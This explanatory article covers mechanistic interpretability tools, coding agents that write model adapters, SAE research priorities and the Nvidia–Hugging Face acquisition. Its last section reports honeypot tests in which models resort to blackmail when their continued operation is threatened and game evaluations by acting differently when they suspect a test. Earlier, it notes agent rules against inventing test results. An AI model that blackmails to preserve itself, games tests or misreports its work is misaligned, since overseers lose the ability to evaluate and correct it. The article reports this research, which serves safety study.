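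The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That purchase worried AI specialists who use the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open.

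Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry's models and hardware, and that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips. Huang resigned in November, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that the company would "keep fighting for open-source AI", as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month.

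HF Transformers is open source, so other developers could continue it if Nvidia neglected it. The Hugging Face website would be harder to replace, because it stores a great many models, checkpoints and dictionaries, some of which may have no public copy elsewhere. Researchers who depend on a particular checkpoint should keep their own copy, whoever owns the company. A sudden closure seems unlikely, but a gradual shift towards Nvidia's hardware is more plausible and would mainly hurt groups that use other chips.

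### Adapters and engines written with coding agents

Larson's plan to have Claude draft adapters may lead to automating the whole job. TransformerLens now has a command, `/add-model-support`, that starts the process in Claude Code. TransformerLens lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of adapters, including one for Marian, a family of 154 translation models. The code for Marian had to handle fixed position encodings, scaled embeddings and an extra bias on the final logits. It also fixed a crash in a component that other models share.

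The English-to-German Marian model used for testing scored 100 in two phases of the verification suite and 89 in the last. The last phase is normally the GPT-2 legibility test, so the 89 probably means little for a model that writes German.

Agents are well suited to this work because most new models resemble one that already has an adapter. They probably save many hours of writing, though neither Larson nor Lin gives a measurement. Checking their output is harder. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes how leaving out one setting makes the library silently reshape a model's weights incorrectly. It also warns against tests that only check that a fake object returns the value the test gave it. Such tests always pass and can convince a hurried reviewer.

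The rules for agents seem to be based on mistakes the maintainers have already seen. Agents must not invent test results, skip a failing test or blame a numerical difference on rounding without evidence. Reviewers rerun the tests themselves. Agents therefore shift much of the work from writing code to reviewing it, and a project with one primary maintainer has limited capacity for review.

Lin built all of interp-engine with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance", according to the announcement. Comparing its outputs with those of other engines is a stronger check than reading the code. This comparison works less well for interp-engine's newest hook points, such as those for models with several residual streams, because the same values may not be available in other engines.

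Agents also seem to do better with small, well-explained code. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add hooks to the plug-in fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM itself, so they published an overview of how the plug-in and vLLM work together.

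## How tools and tutorials have influenced what gets studied

Several maintainers of these tools also teach newcomers. A beginner's first library, model and method can become the default for later projects, so the tools may have influenced which questions researchers ask as well as how quickly they answer them. But people also build tools to answer questions they already have, which makes the effect hard to measure.

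### What beginners build

Neel Nanda wrote both TransformerLens and tutorials for it. In one notebook, Exploratory Analysis Demo, the reader studies the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, calculating how much each layer and head contributes to the right name, then patching activations to see where the information travels. In late 2022 he also began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts suggesting research projects, grouped under headings such as toy language models, circuits in the wild, algorithmic problems and superposition (a model representing more concepts than it has dimensions). One reader made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* to help people scan the problems quickly, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work.

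The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a course in London for people who want to work on AI safety. In an early version, learners built a transformer from scratch and generated text with it, then used TransformerLens to find induction heads in a two-layer model. Later, they looked for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. The current interpretability week still includes all of this and adds linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders.

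ARENA is small and selective. Its seventh round, in January and February 2026, received about 370 applications for 30 places, and 29 people took part. The two rounds before that had 28 and 27 participants. In the seventh round, participants rated their confidence in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. For identifying circuits, the rating rose from 4.2 to 8.7. At the end, four participants were already in recruitment processes for jobs in technical AI safety, and another 24 were applying for full-time jobs in the field or planned to. These are self-assessments from the last day of the course, so they don't show what anyone went on to study. Interpretability was only one of three main subjects, with a week each for reinforcement learning and for evaluating language models.

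ARENA can affect research most clearly through the projects that participants do in the final week of the course. Its call for applicants suggests applying the method from the Mary-and-John paper to other circuits, or improving the paper's patching technique. A participant who takes either suggestion starts with TransformerLens and a small model, and already has working code for both.

However, the course also follows the field. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes exercises that grew out of replicating papers, and recommends choosing an area of interpretability where research is currently active. Such material can date quickly. In July 2024, Nanda added a note to his list saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it didn't discuss SAEs. SAEs were already popular by then, so researchers had not needed the list to decide what to work on.

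### Why so many papers use small models

A researcher who wants to try a new way of finding circuits may choose GPT-2 Small because it loads in seconds, the teaching notebooks contain working code for it, and earlier papers have described a circuit to compare the result with. The new paper then gives the next researcher another reason to choose the same model. In this way, a convenient library could concentrate research on a few models even if it supports many others.

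Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey of 184 papers is the closest thing to a count of which models researchers study. Three in five of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU. This shows that researchers mostly study weak models, but not that they study the same ones, because the percentage would be the same whether the papers were clustered on GPT-2 and Pythia or spread over dozens of small models. Testing whether researchers concentrate on the same models would require counting papers by model name.

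A single paper can only illustrate the pattern. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026) tests its method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which it calls "widely adopted". Both models were about two years old by then. The choice looks like habit, but using familiar models also makes results easier to compare with earlier work.

The strongest rival explanation is that larger models take more GPUs and time to study. Released models were already larger than the ones in interpretability papers in 2019–2020, before TransformerLens existed, so the library can't have started the gap. The gap has widened since, but this could have happened without any change in researchers' habits, because companies kept releasing bigger models. Time can be a limit even for a team with enough GPUs. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which built vLLM-Lens, can run models with a trillion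 parameters, but Black and others on the team used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for a study that took two or three days at a hackathon.

Limited compute explains why researchers choose small models, but not why they would choose GPT-2 Small over Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which also runs on a laptop. They may prefer GPT-2 Small because tutorials use it or because some of its circuits are already known, but these reasons are hard to separate because the tutorials teach the known circuits.

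In April 2026, TransformerLens 3.0 added support for thousands of models, many of them no larger than those the library already covered. This makes it possible to separate the effects of tooling and cost on which models get studied. If missing support was the obstacle, papers should spread to the newly supported small models within a year or two. If cost was the obstacle, the typical model size shouldn't change. If neither the choice of models nor their typical size changes, tradition and the value of comparable results are better explanations.

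NDIF allows another test, because its free hardware is only for researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator. If cost matters most, American groups should have moved to larger models faster than similar groups elsewhere since NDIF opened. The comparison would have to account for how many GPUs each group already had.

### Whether free dictionaries increased SAE research

With Gemma Scope, a university group can study SAE latents in every layer of Gemma 2 9B without training any dictionaries itself. It would be surprising if this had no effect on the number of papers, but the timing shows that the release can't have started the wave of interest:

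| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| Early 2024 | Johnny Lin rebuilds Neuronpedia for SAE research |
| April 2024 | DeepMind's interpretability team names scaling SAEs and basic research on them as its two main goals |
| July 2024 | Nanda calls SAEs one of the more interesting areas of the field |
| August 2024 | DeepMind releases Gemma Scope |
| 2025 | AxBench finds that simple baselines beat SAEs; DeepMind lowers the priority of SAE research |
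| Late 2025 | DeepMind releases Gemma Scope 2 |

Google DeepMind set out its two goals in April 2024, four months before Gemma Scope was released. The strongest rival explanation is therefore that *Towards Monosemanticity* persuaded many people that SAEs were promising, and that this interest produced both the later papers and the free dictionaries.

Gemma Scope could still have increased the amount of research after August 2024. The first version of circuit-tracer used its transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and AxBench tested its SAEs. These cases show that researchers used the dictionaries, but not that they would have done less SAE work without them. Some work depends more on the idea of an SAE than on any public collection. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses SAEs with only 16 latents, although Llama Scope has much larger ready-made ones for one of the paper's two models.

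Comparing Gemma 2 with a similar model that had no public dictionaries would measure the effect of the release better than a monthly count of SAE papers, which was probably rising anyway. Suppose that SAE papers on Gemma 2 went from 5 in the year before the release to 25 in the year after, and those on the other model went from 5 to 15 (these numbers are invented). If both would otherwise have risen equally, the dictionaries account for 10 of the 25. But some of those 10 papers might otherwise have been about the other model, in which case the dictionaries changed which model people studied and added less SAE research than the comparison suggests. Counting all SAE papers by groups that could not have trained their own dictionaries would help to distinguish the two effects.

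Free dictionaries also make it easier to find faults with SAEs. AxBench used Gemma Scope to compare SAEs with prompting and simple averages, and David Chanin used it to test how noisy the benchmarks are. An increase in papers about SAEs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have more confidence in them.

### Why DeepMind lowered the priority of SAEs

DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful requests. A classifier for this has to work on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

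The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the residual stream, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents is less able to learn them. If the latents match real concepts, the restricted probe should detect harmful intent and generalize better to new prompts.

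They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some examples included jailbreaks or instructions that made a harmful text innocent, such as asking how many words it contains. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions. The most reliable results came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

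| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the residual stream | nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
| One SAE latent | couldn't fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE latents | did well on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on new ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | significantly worse on new prompts than the ordinary linear probe |

The last row suggests that the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

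The SAEs did help the researchers find and remove formatting differences between the two training sets, such as prompts ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this cleaning slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned the brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when looking for spurious correlations and low-quality data. Their SAE probes also did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every setting they tried.

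*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team repeatedly found an apparent advantage for SAEs that disappeared once they built a strong enough baseline. The team says they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the result more believable, though the two projects aren't fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Smith and colleagues say their probing results alone wouldn't have made them change direction. Other negative findings, including AxBench's on steering, also influenced them, as did how few clear successes SAEs had produced after so much work. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was probably somewhat over-invested in them. They turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

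### Why DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 anyway

When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it repeated that basic SAE research was no longer a priority, but hoped other researchers would find the collection useful. It expected the newer Gemma 3 models to let researchers study more complex behaviour, and it had focused more on chat models.

This is consistent with the earlier decision, because Smith and colleagues had recommended keeping SAEs for exploring mysterious failures, where a researcher has no labelled examples and so can't train a probe. They also thought outside work on SAEs was still valuable if it focused on the fundamental limits of SAEs instead of small gains in reconstruction. Few outsiders could do that work on a recent model without dictionaries from a large company. The chat SAEs in the new collection also follow the team's recommendation to start with an SAE for the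 base model and train it further on chat data.

The release is therefore a poor guide to what DeepMind considered most promising, but it may still influence what others study. According to the announcement, ARENA planned to replace the first Gemma Scope with the new collection in its teaching material. All three guest speakers in ARENA's 2026 interpretability week (Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Nanda) came from the DeepMind team and had helped write the post announcing that the team was giving SAEs lower priority. Participants could have heard the speakers argue against over-investing in SAEs while learning to use the team's dictionaries. A record of what participants worked on afterwards would show whether the exercises or the advice had more effect.

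Across the field, some of the people who build tools also help list the open problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer and broader list than Nanda's. Its 29 authors include Nanda, Joseph Bloom of SAELens, David Bau of nnsight, Atticus Geiger of pyvene and Stella Biderman of Pythia. If research later moves towards these problems, it will be hard to tell whether people followed the list, the tools, or the same interests that produced both.

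### Fast engines, probes and circuits

A tool can also affect the choice of method. vLLM-Lens makes it quick to read and change the residual stream, which is enough for probes and steering. Circuit analysis usually needs more, such as the output of each attention head or the gradients that attribution methods use. An inference server normally discards the values needed to calculate gradients. A researcher who wants to study a trillion-parameter model quickly may therefore train a probe, even if circuit analysis would suit the question better.

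The design of vLLM-Lens fits this account, but its history suggests that the choice of method came first and determined what the tool could do. Its developers wanted to build a tool for "top-down" techniques, which they define as locating or changing information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. They wanted to run probes on models during safety audits, and they left out most other hook points because they didn't need them yet.

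Changes in safety priorities are the strongest rival explanation for the interest in probes and steering. An auditor who needs to know soon whether a model is lying can use a fairly accurate detector without understanding the mechanism. Smith and colleagues gave people another reason to use probes before vLLM-Lens existed. The linear probes in their tests were very accurate and needed little compute, and they recommended using them to monitor unsafe behaviour. Circuit analysis of large models also has obstacles that a better inference engine wouldn't remove, since someone has to train a transcoder for every MLP and reading a single attribution graph takes a lot of work.

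interp-engine should provide some evidence on this, since it combines similar speed with hook points inside the attention layers. If missing hook points had been holding back circuit research, there should be more of it on large models in the year after the August 2026 release. Continued scarcity would point to the other obstacles. It would also help to see what people add to vLLM-Lens. If few users add hooks for attention heads, most probably didn't want to study circuits with it.

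University teaching still covers both kinds of method. *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* describes a 2025–26 University of Amsterdam course in which Carcassi has student groups apply existing libraries to a shared model. They can choose from methods including SAEs, transcoders, activation patching and circuit identification. Circuit research could easily continue on small models while people studying the largest ones mostly use probes and steering.

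### Evaluation gaming that smaller models didn't show

Bloom, who co-founded Decode Research and helped maintain SAELens, now leads the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team. In 2026 Read and colleagues on that team tested open-weight models with "alignment honeypots", scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. One was Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment, in which a model can resort to blackmail when its goals or continued operation are threatened. The researchers looked for remarks in the models' written reasoning that they might be in a test, and compared the models' behaviour with and without those remarks.

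GLM-5 showed signs of gaming the honeypots, that is, changing its behaviour because it suspected a test. The larger Kimi K2.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly a quarter of runs of the blackmail scenario, but it was about as likely to attempt blackmail in those runs as in the others. Read and colleagues did not find evaluation gaming in smaller models, so a team that could run only small models would have had none to explain.

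Size is only one possible reason. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were also newer than many of the models that interpretability researchers use, and their developers trained them differently. In a post, Bharadwaj cites research by Goodfire and the institute that found newer open-weight models mention more often that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a testing company in Singapore, tested the next versions of both models on its own version of Anthropic's scenarios. It gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 a score of 39%. Neo Research counts a model as aware only if it also adjusts its answers, so these scores aren't comparable with the figure for Kimi K2.5.

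Small models also appear to have an early form of the same ability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues trained linear probes on 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used the probes to measure how well each model's activations distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and found that this improved with model size along a power law. Small models may therefore be useful for studying how a model recognises a test. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so these results can't show when a model will start to behave differently because of that information.

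To separate the effects of size and training on evaluation awareness, researchers could compare models that differ in only one of them. Bharadwaj points to Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, which both have 32 billion parameters and share the same base model and training data. The later version just had more training, so any difference in evaluation awareness between them can't come from size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need a family of models like Pythia, with the same training at every size, but capable enough to recognise a test.

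This case also weakens the idea that tools determine which questions people ask. Read and colleagues found the behaviour by reading the models' output, without hooks or dictionaries. The developers of vLLM-Lens then cited the finding as a reason to build a faster tool for large models. The team needed tools for the next stage, when it used steering vectors to try to suppress GLM-5's awareness of being tested and repeated the blackmail scenario, as Anthropic had done with its own models.
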